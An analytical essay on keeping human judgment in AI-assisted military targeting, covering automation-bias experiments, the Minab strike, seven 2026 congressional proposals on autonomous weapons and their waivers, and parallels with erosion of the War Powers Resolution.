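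On September 16, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions, and that the problem extends beyond weapons that engage targets on their own, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The witnesses were probably the five people from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. They gave expert opinion, and the main facts about Minab still come from unnamed officials. One of the five, former State Department official Steven Feldstein, later told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

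### Experiments on checking a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested it in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), two experiments with more than 500 participants in all. Each person watched a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, identified it as an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their answer.

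The robot's advice was random, but when it contradicted people's decisions, they reversed them more than half the time in the first experiment and about two-thirds of the time in the second. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

That is a large effect, but the task was designed to leave people unsure, and they had nothing to check the robot against, whereas a targeting officer can ask for another satellite image. The participants were also not trained analysts. The researchers did not compare hurried people with unhurried ones, so the experiments cannot show how much of the effect came from time pressure. The results fit the officers' account of Gaza better than they fit Minab, where people reportedly ignored a warning.

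Thorough training might help, but a short course could leave officers too reliant on a powerful AI tool. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this bias leveled off among those who knew most.

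### Could faster machines leave more time for judgment?

Supporters of targeting software argue that it can improve human decisions by taking over the clerical work. Suppose an analyst spends three hours assembling the file on a target and twenty minutes judging it, and software cuts the assembly to ten minutes. In the same 200 minutes, the analyst can now judge one target for more than three hours or six targets for about 23 minutes each, so each target gets more time for judgment than before. But if the commander wants twenty targets, assembling the files takes all 200 minutes and leaves none for judgment.

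So how carefully people check targets depends on how many targets commanders ask for and how many reviewers they have, not just on the software. Semafor reports that Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. That would leave time for much more scrutiny, but Feldstein's account suggests that commanders have mostly used the time saved to carry out more strikes.

Software may also catch mistakes that people miss. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts think an automatic check against public sources such as Google Maps could flag a suspicious site for human review. Such a check might well have caught the school in Minab. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the American command in the region has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This is a sensible response, but the military has not published error rates from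 before or after the change.

The published accuracy figures are less encouraging, though old. Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. AI has improved greatly since then, so the gap may have narrowed or closed. The figures also measure Maven and the analysts separately, but how well they work together is what matters for approval.

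People also make mistakes without AI. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the enemy's position. He gave permission to fire, and his men hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software comparing the reports might have flagged a contradiction, but he still wants a person to make the decision in close combat, where so much depends on reading people's intentions.

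### Approval that stays on paper

Minab is hard to call erosion in the sense used so far, because nobody is known to have invoked an exception. People apparently approved the target, as Cooper said they always do. Someone applying the measures used for the War Powers Resolution would find no trigger or waiver to examine. Commanders could still have a human decide, as promised, while giving that person less time, older data or fewer colleagues.

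Determining whether reviewers really assess targets requires records other than the approvals themselves, such as how long reviewers spent on each target, how often they rejected one, and when someone last verified the underlying intelligence. If a reviewer approves all 5,000 recommendations, either the software is remarkably good or the reviewer is not really assessing them. No such figures are public for the Iran war, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers really assessed the targets.

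There is no earlier baseline either, and we can't assume that approval used to be careful. During the Kosovo war in 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that his agency had the wrong location for the intended target, and that the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. It was the only target the CIA nominated during the war, and officials approved it without AI.

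## 2026: new rules on autonomous weapons and the exceptions written into them

In 2026 members of Congress tried to turn the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons into law. At least seven proposals appeared between March and July, six of them led by Democrats, and all seven allow exceptions. Two would let the Secretary of Defense suspend the requirement of human judgment itself, whereas the waiver in the 2023 directive removes only the review by senior officials.

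### Two memoranda and a dispute with a supplier

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo on January 9. Basumallik and colleagues quote its slogan "speed wins" and its argument that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well an AI system does what people intend). People usually justify emergency exceptions the same way, by arguing that waiting is more dangerous than acting on an imperfect judgment. Hegseth applied the argument to everyday policy, where there is no emergency whose end would bring back the ordinary rules.

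In February the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on September 25, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a court in California had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

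The government's objection to Anthropic's terms was reasonable, because they would have let a private supplier decide what soldiers could do in a war. But without such terms, the main limits left are the law of war and the directive, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive whenever it likes. That is probably one reason members of Congress wanted a statute.

On June 5 Donald Trump signed a memorandum directing the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year after that. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the stated aims were to keep up with AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities" and to adopt systems that "respect the chain of command". While the revision was pending, Tan argued that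 the Pentagon's definitions needed an update but not an overhaul.

The 90 days ended on September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 version and its waiver apparently still apply. The Pentagon could have changed the text without publishing it, but the defense bill for fiscal 2024 requires it to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change.

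The Pentagon has moved faster on organization than on updating its rule for autonomous weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on December 2 that an internal memo had set deadlines for starting it. By then the update to the rule was apparently three months late.

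### The exceptions compared

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* on March 17, a few weeks after the break with Anthropic. In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, and Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Senator Adam Schiff wrote the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, and Senator Mark Kelly wrote the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

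In the House, Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, drafted an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would have added a short section to the annual defense bill. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, wrote the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Notice to Congress | Consequence of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | "Extraordinary circumstances", and an error rate no worse than trained humans' | Secretary of Defense, who cannot delegate | One year, renewable | Within 5 days after | None stated |
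| Barrett | "Imminent threat" to national security | Secretary | No limit | Within 5 days after | None stated |
| Coons-Reed: updated legal review | "Real-world conflict" or "compelling national interest" | Under secretary for research and engineering | No clear limit | None for each waiver | None stated |
| Coons-Reed: unmonitored weapons | Safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives | Secretary, unless a committee objects | No limit | 30 days before | None stated |
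| Gillibrand: late notice | "Extraordinary circumstances" | Secretary | Delays one notice | Within 48 hours after | None stated |
| Gillibrand: banned weapons | A mission that supervised weapons cannot accomplish | Congress, by joint resolution | Three years, renewable | Request comes before fielding | Renewal requires certified compliance |
| Schiff | Too little time to approve each interception, and no foreseeable death or serious injury | Nobody named | Permanent | None for each use | None stated for the exception |
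| Kelly | Interception of incoming threats under human supervision | Nobody named | Permanent | None for each use | None stated |
| Beyer | Missile defense, or interception of weapons used against the country or its forces | Nobody named | Permanent | None for each use | None stated |

Suppose war with a coastal power seems a week away. The Navy wants to send in drones that search for mobile missile launchers and attack them without a person's approval, because it expects jamming to cut every radio link.

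Under Barrett's amendment, the Secretary could declare an imminent threat, sign a waiver that day, and tell Congress within five days. Slotkin's bill would allow this only if testers had already compared the drones' mistakes with those of human operators. The Coons-Reed bill would require the Secretary to finish a review and then give the committees 30 days to object, so the drones could not be used at the start of the war. Under Gillibrand's bill, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution naming the drones. Kelly's bill would require a certificate from the Pentagon's chief weapons tester.

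Beyer's bill would probably prohibit the drones for its first five years, because a commander would have to check every target against a second source and could not do so once the links were down. It is less clear whether Schiff's bill would prohibit them. It would bar a drone that loses contact from attacking any target, including "general classes" of target, that an operator had not "previously selected". A service could argue that an operator who selected missile launchers as a class before takeoff had met this condition. That would be a strange result, because Schiff apparently added "general classes" to make the Pentagon's old rule on lost communications stricter.

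### What the waivers by Slotkin and Barrett would suspend

Slotkin and Barrett both start from the directive's central standard. Slotkin would ban lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", while Barrett's version covers only "offensive" lethal force and omits supervision. A waiver would lift the ban under either proposal, so Congress would be creating, apparently for the first time, a statutory power to use lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment.

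Either proposal would still leave the Secretary with less freedom than he has now, because he can change the present directive if he finds it inconvenient. But the word "appropriate" creates a problem with the waivers. The Secretary would need one only if he thought the level of human judgment was not appropriate, and he would decide what is. It would usually be easier for him to conclude that very little judgment was appropriate in the circumstances, in which case he would sign nothing and Congress would receive no notice. Presidents have treated the War Powers Resolution in much the same way, by sending reports that do not concede that hostilities have begun.

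The strongest safeguard in Slotkin's bill requires the Secretary to certify that the weapon is no more likely to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent" than trained people doing the same job under the same conditions. If trained crews make such a mistake in 1 engagement out of 100, testers would need about 300 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the weapon does no worse. Those trials would take time, so the requirement could stop a hasty waiver that "extraordinary circumstances" would otherwise allow.

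The bill sets no confidence level, so a Secretary in a hurry might accept 20 trials without a failure. A weapon that fails one time in ten would pass all 20 about 12 percent of the time. An equal error rate also permits more total errors if the machine attacks ten times as many targets. And the test depends on what the commander intended. If commanders meant to strike the building in Minab because an old database listed it as part of a military base, a weapon that hit it would have worked as intended.

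A waiver under Slotkin's bill would last up to a year, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to a year each time. He would have to certify the facts himself and notify Congress separately about development, fielding and any substantial modification. The notices would include test results, the area and period of intended use, and the procedures for switching the weapon off.

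Barrett's amendment has fewer safeguards. It would require the Secretary to tell Congress how long a waiver will last, but sets no maximum. It has no test of error rates and does not prevent the Secretary from delegating the decision. It also does not define "imminent threat", a phrase whose meaning the executive branch had already loosened by 2016. Barrett's wording is looser still, because it refers to a threat "to United States national security", which need not be an attack.

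The word "offensive" could matter more than the waiver. A commander who describes an attack as defensive would not need a waiver, and the amendment does not define the difference between offensive and defensive attacks either. In July Trump called his renewed air strikes on Iran "defensive". If the Pentagon used the word as broadly, few attacks would fall under Barrett's ban.

Both proposals let the notice arrive up to five days after the waiver. That delay is defensible if missiles are on their way, but less so for a weapon program that has taken years. Another House amendment from the same summer, on the cost of bringing foreign troops to joint exercises, would have made the Secretary justify a waiver at least 30 days in advance, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of floor amendments. Advance notice is easier to give for exercises than for emergencies, however,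 because exercises are scheduled.

### The Coons-Reed bill and the committee veto

The Coons-Reed bill matters most because the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted much of it. The bill would keep one review before development and another before fielding, but put fewer officials in charge of them. The under secretary for research and engineering would verify the weapon at both stages, and would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs only before fielding. The under secretary for policy, who now has to approve at both stages, would have no required role. The bill would also add a stricter rule that each approval expires after three years.

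The bill does not settle what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. Its two levels classify weapons by risk. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no danger to human life, and at Level 2 if the danger would be moderate or high. The bill does not state how much judgment a person must exercise at either level.

The bill's exemption for defensive weapons is wider than the directive's. Coons and Reed kept the requirement for supervision, the limit to materiel targets and the condition of a sudden or massed attack, but dropped the requirements that the defense be local and protect a staffed base or crewed vehicle. A network of interceptors covering a whole region could qualify. The bill would also exempt these weapons from its general requirement for human judgment and consistent monitoring, whereas the directive exempts them only from senior review. A separate ban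 on lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply to them.

The bill would let the under secretary for research and engineering waive an updated legal review when the military deploys a weapon "in response to real-world conflict or for compelling national interest". The preliminary legal review would already have taken place, and soldiers would still have to obey the law of war. But the updated review exists because weapons often change substantially between design and deployment. The bill also lets the under secretary "temporarily" waive the review "for longer than one year", which sets no upper limit. The drafters may have meant "no longer than".

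"Real-world conflict" is a weak trigger because it would apply throughout any war. The under secretary, whose job is to develop new weapons, could skip the legal review just before soldiers use a weapon in combat, when the review is most useful.

The most unusual exception covers weapons that no operator continuously monitors. The Secretary could exempt one if three conditions held:

- He had completed the ordinary review and found the weapon safer and more reliable for its intended use than approved alternatives under continuous human supervision.
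- He had notified the congressional defense committees of the intended use.
- None of those committees had objected within 30 days.

The four committees are the armed services and appropriations committees of each house. On paper this is a strong check, because Congress would learn about the weapon beforehand and any one of the committees could block it without Congress passing a law.

That also makes it vulnerable. An objection would change the Secretary's legal position by stopping an exemption that would otherwise have taken effect. Under *INS v. Chadha*, Congress can change that position only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Orders to withdraw troops under section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution at least need a vote of both houses, while here a majority of one committee would be enough.

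The clause's defenders could argue that Congress never has to grant an exemption and may attach conditions to those it grants. That argument did not save the veto in *Chadha*, which Congress had also attached to a power it need not have granted. Defenders could also point out that Congress may lawfully require an official to report a plan and then wait. But a waiting period gives Congress time to pass a law, while under this clause the committee's objection would itself decide the matter.

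A court would next have to decide whether the rest of the exemption could stand. In *Chadha* the justices struck down the House's veto but left the attorney general's power to let people stay in the country. If judges treated the Coons-Reed clause the same way, the Secretary could notify the committees, wait 30 days and field the weapon over their objections. They might instead decide that Congress would not have created the exemption without the veto, and strike down both. Unmonitored weapons would then have to meet the bill's ordinary monitoring requirement.

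A court might never consider the clause. These committees write the Pentagon's budget and policy bills, so a Secretary might respect their objection even if he had no legal duty to. He would have more reason to do so over a routine peacetime purchase than over a weapon that commanders were demanding in a war.

### Bills without a waiver for human judgment

Gillibrand's bill, the strictest, would ban the Pentagon from developing, buying, fielding or using autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions. These include supervised defense of bases and crewed vehicles against attack by materiel, interception of surface-to-air missiles, and non-lethal force such as jamming.

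The bill would also make these categorical exemptions easier to monitor. Thirty days before fielding an exempt weapon, the Secretary would have to certify to the defense committees which exception applied and why. "Local defense" would mean the defense of a defined area or asset for a defined period, which would make it harder for officials to interpret the phrase broadly. The certification requirement would create a great deal of paperwork because it would also cover semi-autonomous weapons, including ordinary "fire and forget" missiles. Committees that receive hundreds of certificates may stop reading them.

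A weapon outside the list would need a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission. The Secretary would first have to explain in a classified annex why a semi-autonomous weapon could not do the job. If a committee did not act within 20 days after a member introduced the resolution, it would go to the floor, where the Senate could debate it for at most ten hours. Unlike the Coons-Reed clause, this procedure satisfies *Chadha*, because the resolution would pass both houses and go to the president. The weapon would also stay banned if Congress did nothing, which reverses the disadvantage Congress has when it tries to end a war.

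Gillibrand included an emergency exception, but it affects only the timing of a notice. The Pentagon would normally have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed a category of high-risk AI, including autonomous weapons. In extraordinary circumstances, the Secretary could notify them up to 48 hours after deployment. The 30-day certificate for exempt weapons has no such exception, so the emergency exception would be of little use for a new defensive gun.

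Schiff's bill would require a senior commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". No official could waive this requirement. A defensive system would be exempt if a person did not have time to approve each interception and nobody was likely to die or suffer serious injury. This exemption probably has the narrowest trigger in any of the proposals, because it depends on the time available and not on an official's view of national security. Schiff would also require senior review of base defenses whose firing zone covers densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure.

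The drafting is less careful than the idea. The exemption covers systems that defend against incoming munitions "or" "unmanned aircraft systems". Read literally, it covers drones themselves, though Schiff presumably meant defenses against them. The bill's toughest provision also has a drafting flaw. The Pentagon would have to review all the covered weapons it already uses and "immediately cease all use" of any that the Secretary could not certify. Yet the Secretary's plan for fixing each of these weapons must include any justification for its "continued use", so an official could reasonably conclude that a weapon could stay in use if the plan justified it.

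Kelly's bill gives approval power to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who runs the Pentagon's weapons testing. A weapon that can select and attack targets without supervision could enter service only if the director certified it, after an independent team had tried to deceive and jam it. The director's office does not develop or buy weapons, so it has less reason than the research office to want a program to succeed. The bill's design rules are weaker. Weapons must let people supervise them, intervene, and take manual control when something goes wrong, but each requirement applies only "when appropriate given system design". An engineer who leaves out the means to intervene could argue that intervention is not appropriate for that design.

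Beyer's bill is the only one of the seven that would require a separate check on each target suggested by AI. For five years, a commander or operator would have to verify the target with a second source, or with data not generated exclusively by AI. This requirement addresses the kind of mistake people apparently made in Minab, but it might not have prevented that one. Because people had compiled the outdated database entry, a commander or operator could have satisfied the rule by checking the software's suggestion against it.

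Beyer's rule for lethal decisions also allows oversight alone, since it requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". His bill exempts missile defense systems and other defenses against weapons used against the United States or its forces. A gun on an American destroyer that shot down a drone attacking a merchant ship might not qualify for the exemption, although American forces did much the same thing in the Strait of Hormuz in May.

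### Why the sponsors allow exceptions

None of these sponsors is trying to keep AI out of the armed forces. Slotkin's bill opens by declaring that the United States "must aggressively adopt" AI, and the Coons-Reed bill would make it official policy to "maximize" the use of autonomy as far as practicable. All seven proposals would allow machines to intercept incoming weapons without a person approving each shot, which few people would object to.

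The argument for a general waiver rests instead on what Congress cannot foresee. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a law could let the Pentagon depart from the rules when warranted, since restrictions might prove too rigid or quickly become outdated. AI has changed fast enough to make this a serious concern. An enemy might also field a weapon that human operators are too slow to counter. Beyer takes the problem seriously too. His bill contains no waiver, but it would require a report after a year on how often the new rules had prevented or delayed the use of force.

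People who want fewer restrictions can argue that the bills would make this worse. Hegseth's January memo treats delay as the greater danger, and a military service that had to wait for a joint resolution under Gillibrand's bill could lose a short war before Congress voted. Michael Horowitz argues that legal review already excludes unlawful weapons, which suggests the milder objection that a statutory ban might add more delay than protection.

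Human Rights Watch's objection to the directive's waiver applies more strongly to a waiver of human judgment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Senate committee's text as "largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons".

The case for exempting interception is much stronger than the case for a general waiver. Officials know in advance that missiles will arrive quickly, so Congress can describe that situation and limit the exemption to it. The terms "extraordinary circumstances" and "imminent threat" describe no particular situation, so the Secretary has to decide afterwards what Congress would have allowed.

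### What Congress has adopted so far

The defense bill that Congress passes almost every year is the most likely way for any of this to become law. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The bill would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, compared with Trump's 90 days. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and identify who authorizes, supervises and ends each use of force.

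The Senate committee finished its version on June 10, two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. The Arms Control Association reported that the Republican majority accepted language that largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and adds substantial parts of Kelly's. Weapons would have to let a person supervise and stop them, and would have to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The committee also made the testing office responsible for checking that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave it with too few people to do so.

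The Arms Control Association's account does not mention the clause that lets one committee block an unmonitored weapon, so it is unclear whether the committee kept it. Basumallik and colleagues say the committee's text does not directly address the directive's existing waiver for urgent military need, and they are uncertain whether that waiver would survive. If Congress requires human judgment by law and does not change the waiver, the Pentagon's lawyers will be the first to decide how the two apply together.

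Barrett's amendment apparently never reached a vote. He submitted it on June 16, but the House Republican Cloakroom's list of more than 300 floor amendments includes only one from him, on a system for preventing aircraft collisions. The list skips one number, so the omission is not conclusive. The House did adopt, by voice vote, an amendment by André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, that would require the Pentagon to publish, as far as practicable, an unclassified summary of each semiannual report on its policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The summaries would give the public some information about how the policy was working, but would not necessarily list waivers.

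Congress has to reconcile the House bill, H.R. 8800, with the Senate bill, S. 4784, before it can send a single text to the president. POGO (2026), a group that monitors government spending and misconduct, described the legislation as "almost done", but no final version appears to have become law by early December. Any bill that Congress has not passed when the new members take office on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

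## Would exceptions for autonomous weapons erode in the same way?

Exceptions for autonomous weapons will probably erode, but only some in the way the War Powers Resolution did. A waiver for a weapon program resembles a president's decision to use force, because a senior official grants it and it leaves a written record. Approval of single shots is different, because a crew may use an exception more often in two weeks than presidents have in fifty years.

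### Did the War Powers Resolution erode?

Some people deny that the war-powers record shows erosion, because they think the 60-day limit was never valid and presidents who got around it were correcting an unconstitutional law. Nixon made this argument in his veto message, and *INS v. Chadha* later supported part of it. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) notes that Trump revived the argument this spring. It also mentions a Justice Department opinion from the early George W. Bush years, which implied that Congress cannot restrict a president's response to a grave enough threat. No president has relied on that opinion, but nobody has formally withdrawn it.

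Presidents have mostly argued that the War Powers Resolution's 60-day deadline did not apply to them, rather than treating the law as void, and the Office of Legal Counsel accepted in 1980 that Congress could generally set a deadline. The definition of "hostilities" was narrow and kept changing to suit the operation. A defender could say that lawyers often read a doubtful law narrowly to avoid a constitutional fight, which might explain the narrowness but not the changes. According to JURIST's *The 60-Day Clock Is Still Running* (2026), no earlier president had claimed that a ceasefire suspends the count, although there were several ceasefires in Lebanon in the 1980s.

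Even if Nixon was right, his objection would hardly apply to autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive is the executive branch's own rule, and the Constitution expressly lets Congress make rules for the armed forces.

Another explanation is that Congress chose to give up its power. Matthew Waxman, a law professor writing in the collection by Bridgeman and colleagues, argues that most members never wanted to use it. A member gains little by taking a firm position on a war and can lose a lot if the war goes badly. The president has to decide, while members can wait and criticize. Waxman's best evidence comes from Bosnia, Kosovo and Libya, where Congress did not formally approve the operations within sixty days and sometimes barely objected when government lawyers stretched the law.

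This explains much of the record up to 2011. It explains less after that, because majorities in both houses voted against American involvement in Yemen in 2019 and against fighting Iran in 2020 and 2026, and the president vetoed or ignored what they passed. Acquiescence also causes erosion, so it can't be evidence that none took place. Ruhl blames the same congressional silence, and the retreat of the courts, for what he regards as the president's usurpation of the power to declare war.

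Anderson thinks the 60-day limit still has some effect. In his account, presidents practice "conspicuous compliance", adjusting both their legal arguments and their operations so that they appear to obey the limit. His best example is the naval mission the United States began in the Strait of Hormuz on May 4. Hegseth called it "temporary" and separate from the war, and Rubio said that American forces would shoot only if shot at first. A short defensive mission is easier to fit within the law than an open-ended one. The deadline also changed at least one vote, that of Senator Susan Collins, who began opposing the war on the stated ground that continuing it past 60 days was unlawful.

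Defense One's *Why the War Powers Resolution deadline doesn't actually constrain presidents* (2026) calls the same deadline "a toothless milestone". The war was still going on in late November, which supports that harsher description. Anderson also concedes that compliance had become less visible. Earlier presidents who treated clashes as separate events usually filed a report on each one, but by early May Trump had publicly filed none for the clashes during the ceasefire.

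Still, in July Trump claimed a new sixty days instead of declaring the law void. Waxman cites studies finding that congressional politics affect how often presidents use force and how likely they are to use it in a crisis. Congress can also restrain a president by other means, as in 2018, when a condition that senators attached to a defense bill helped end American refueling of the Saudi-led coalition's aircraft over Yemen. If the deadline ever persuaded a president not to start a war, that case would not appear in a count of reports.

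A rule can erode without losing all its effect. Presidents came to use force for longer, on a larger scale and for more reasons, even though the text did not change. Congress shares the blame for this partial erosion.

### Slippery slopes and ratchets

Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as a case where a decision that a person might welcome makes it materially more likely that others will later make one that the same person opposes. He argues that the risk depends on whether later decision-makers are likely to draw a line between the two decisions, not just on whether someone can. Anyone can distinguish a gun that shoots down missiles from a drone that hunts soldiers, but a commander who has come to trust the gun may still be more willing to accept the drone.

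Volokh treats the slippery slope as a metaphor for several separate mechanisms and asks which are plausible in a given case. For example, he lists six ways in which gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible. One is that registration would make confiscation easier, because the government would know which houses to search. Similarly, once the Navy has paid for interceptors that can choose their own targets, using the same technology for attack might take little more than new software and a new order. Volokh did not focus on decisions by executive officials, however, so this argument extends his theory.

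*Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) studies executives in emergencies and describes how governments reinterpret existing laws to meet a crisis, so that "the law on the books does not change" but its practical effect does. Gross thinks these interpretations tend to outlast the crisis, and that each one becomes the starting point for the next, which may need to go further.

Gross's examples from Israel show both habits. In 1945 the British authorities in Palestine issued emergency regulations that the Jewish community denounced as the work of a police state. Menachem Begin, as leader of the opposition in 1951, called them Nazi and tyrannical. His own government later reformed them but declared that the country could not give up special measures, and most of the regulations were still in force when Gross wrote. Israeli governments also had a separate power to issue emergency regulations. At first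 they used it sparingly and mainly for security, but after the war of 1973 they used it almost routinely in labor disputes and monetary matters.

Two other law professors make the opposing case. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) criticize the belief that emergencies work like a ratchet. They argue that nobody has identified a mechanism that would let executive power rise in each crisis and then stop it from falling, and that the theory assumes people who agree to emergency powers fail to foresee the consequences. They find it more plausible that executive power grew because of long-term changes in technology and population, and they point out that individual rights may have grown too. *Emergencies and Political Change* (Posner and Vermeule, 2004), a reply to a critic, adds that crises can break up a bad status quo, as when the Civil War led to emancipation and the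 Great Depression led to Social Security.

The War Powers Resolution seems to have the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule say is missing. A president's interpretation takes effect at once, and later presidents' lawyers can cite it. Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to reverse it over a veto, and the courts usually decline to hear the case. But Posner and Vermeule's point about long-term causes is also persuasive here. Since the Second World War, as Waxman notes, the United States has kept large forces permanently ready and promised to defend many allies, which would have made presidents more powerful under almost any statute.

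The directive has no such ratchet. Without asking Congress, a deputy secretary who thinks past waivers were too generous can refuse the next one, and a captain can switch off a gun's automatic mode. A statute with a loosely worded waiver would be harder to repair, because the president could veto a bill to narrow it and Congress might then need two-thirds of both houses to override. This is a drawback of putting the directive into law, but under the present arrangement officials can loosen the directive as easily as they can tighten it.

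Long-term causes matter even more for weapons than for wars. Missiles have become faster and jamming more common, so armed forces would probably use more autonomy even if no rule had an exception. Executives usually gain authority in emergencies, and Vermeule (2008) suggests separating justified from unjustified growth by asking whether they gain more than a rational legislature would have given them. All seven of the 2026 proposals in Congress would let machines intercept incoming weapons, so growth in that use would pass his test. There is no comparable agreement about weapons that attack people.

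### Which causes carry over?

Five things allowed the exceptions in the War Powers Resolution to grow. Presidents decided for themselves whether an exception applied, each use became a precedent, reasons stayed secret, review came late, and misuse had almost no consequences for them.

How far officials would judge their own case depends on the kind of exception. A service that wants a waiver has to persuade a separate official, the deputy secretary, though both work for the same secretary and may be under the same pressure. A service that wants an exemption is apparently the first to decide whether its own weapon qualifies. A crew under attack has to judge for itself because nobody else can decide in time.

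Precedents work differently below the White House. Justice Department lawyers cite earlier opinions, while a lieutenant with ten seconds to act relies on training and on what the crew did last time. Such habits can still spread through an organization. DiNapoli quotes the general in charge of North American air defense, who told senators in 2020 that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to act at "the speed of relevance". In 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, asked whether a human would always be in the loop for every autonomous decision and answered, "I don't think that's possible anymore." DiNapoli complains that the term "the loop" doesn't specify how much a person must do, and these are only two remarks. But they suggest that officials were getting used to the idea of less human involvement while the directive's central standard stayed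 the same.

Secrecy is likely to be a worse problem for weapons. An enemy who knew that a gun did not fire at slow objects would send slow ones, so the military has a good reason to hide the exact conditions under which a weapon fires. It does not have that reason to hide them from inspectors or congressional committees with security clearances.

Late review does less damage when decisions are frequent. Officers can examine a shot the next morning and change the crew's orders before the next attack, whereas the next war may come years later and look quite different. There is usually time to check the reasons for a program waiver before granting it, because a weapon that has taken years to develop can wait a few more weeks.

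Presidents have lost some votes over misuse but faced few other consequences. Courts were once more willing to intervene. Ruhl recounts that in 1804 the Supreme Court ruled against a Navy captain who had seized a ship on the president's orders, because Congress had not authorized that kind of capture. Anderson thinks judges might intervene again. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the Court held that judges should decide whether a president's action violates a statute, even in foreign affairs, though plaintiffs still need standing to sue.

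The penalty for misusing a weapon would depend on rank. A sailor who disobeys orders can face a court-martial, while a deputy secretary who signs a bad waiver can probably expect hard questions at a hearing.

### A simple model of the threshold

The effect of cheap misuse is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an official has to decide whether to use an emergency exception. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *L* the loss that acting would avert if it is, and *c* the official's expected cost from misuse, which is roughly the chance of getting into trouble multiplied by how bad the trouble would be. The official uses the exception when

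p × L > c

Dividing by *L* gives the threshold, p* = c/L. If *L* is 100 and *c* is 20, the official acts when the chance of a real threat is above 0.2. If *c* falls to 2, a chance above 0.02 is enough.

The table applies both thresholds to 1,000 invented alerts.

| Chance that the threat is real | Alerts | Real threats among them | Used when c = 20? | Used when c = 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6 | No | No |
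| 5% | 240 | 12 | No | Yes |
| 10% | 110 | 11 | No | Yes |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | Yes | Yes |

If misuse has minor rather than serious consequences for the official, the number of alerts that qualify for the exception rises from 50 to 400, while the number of those that are real rises only from about 20 to about 43. The official uses the exception eight times as often, although neither the wording of the rule nor the danger has changed.

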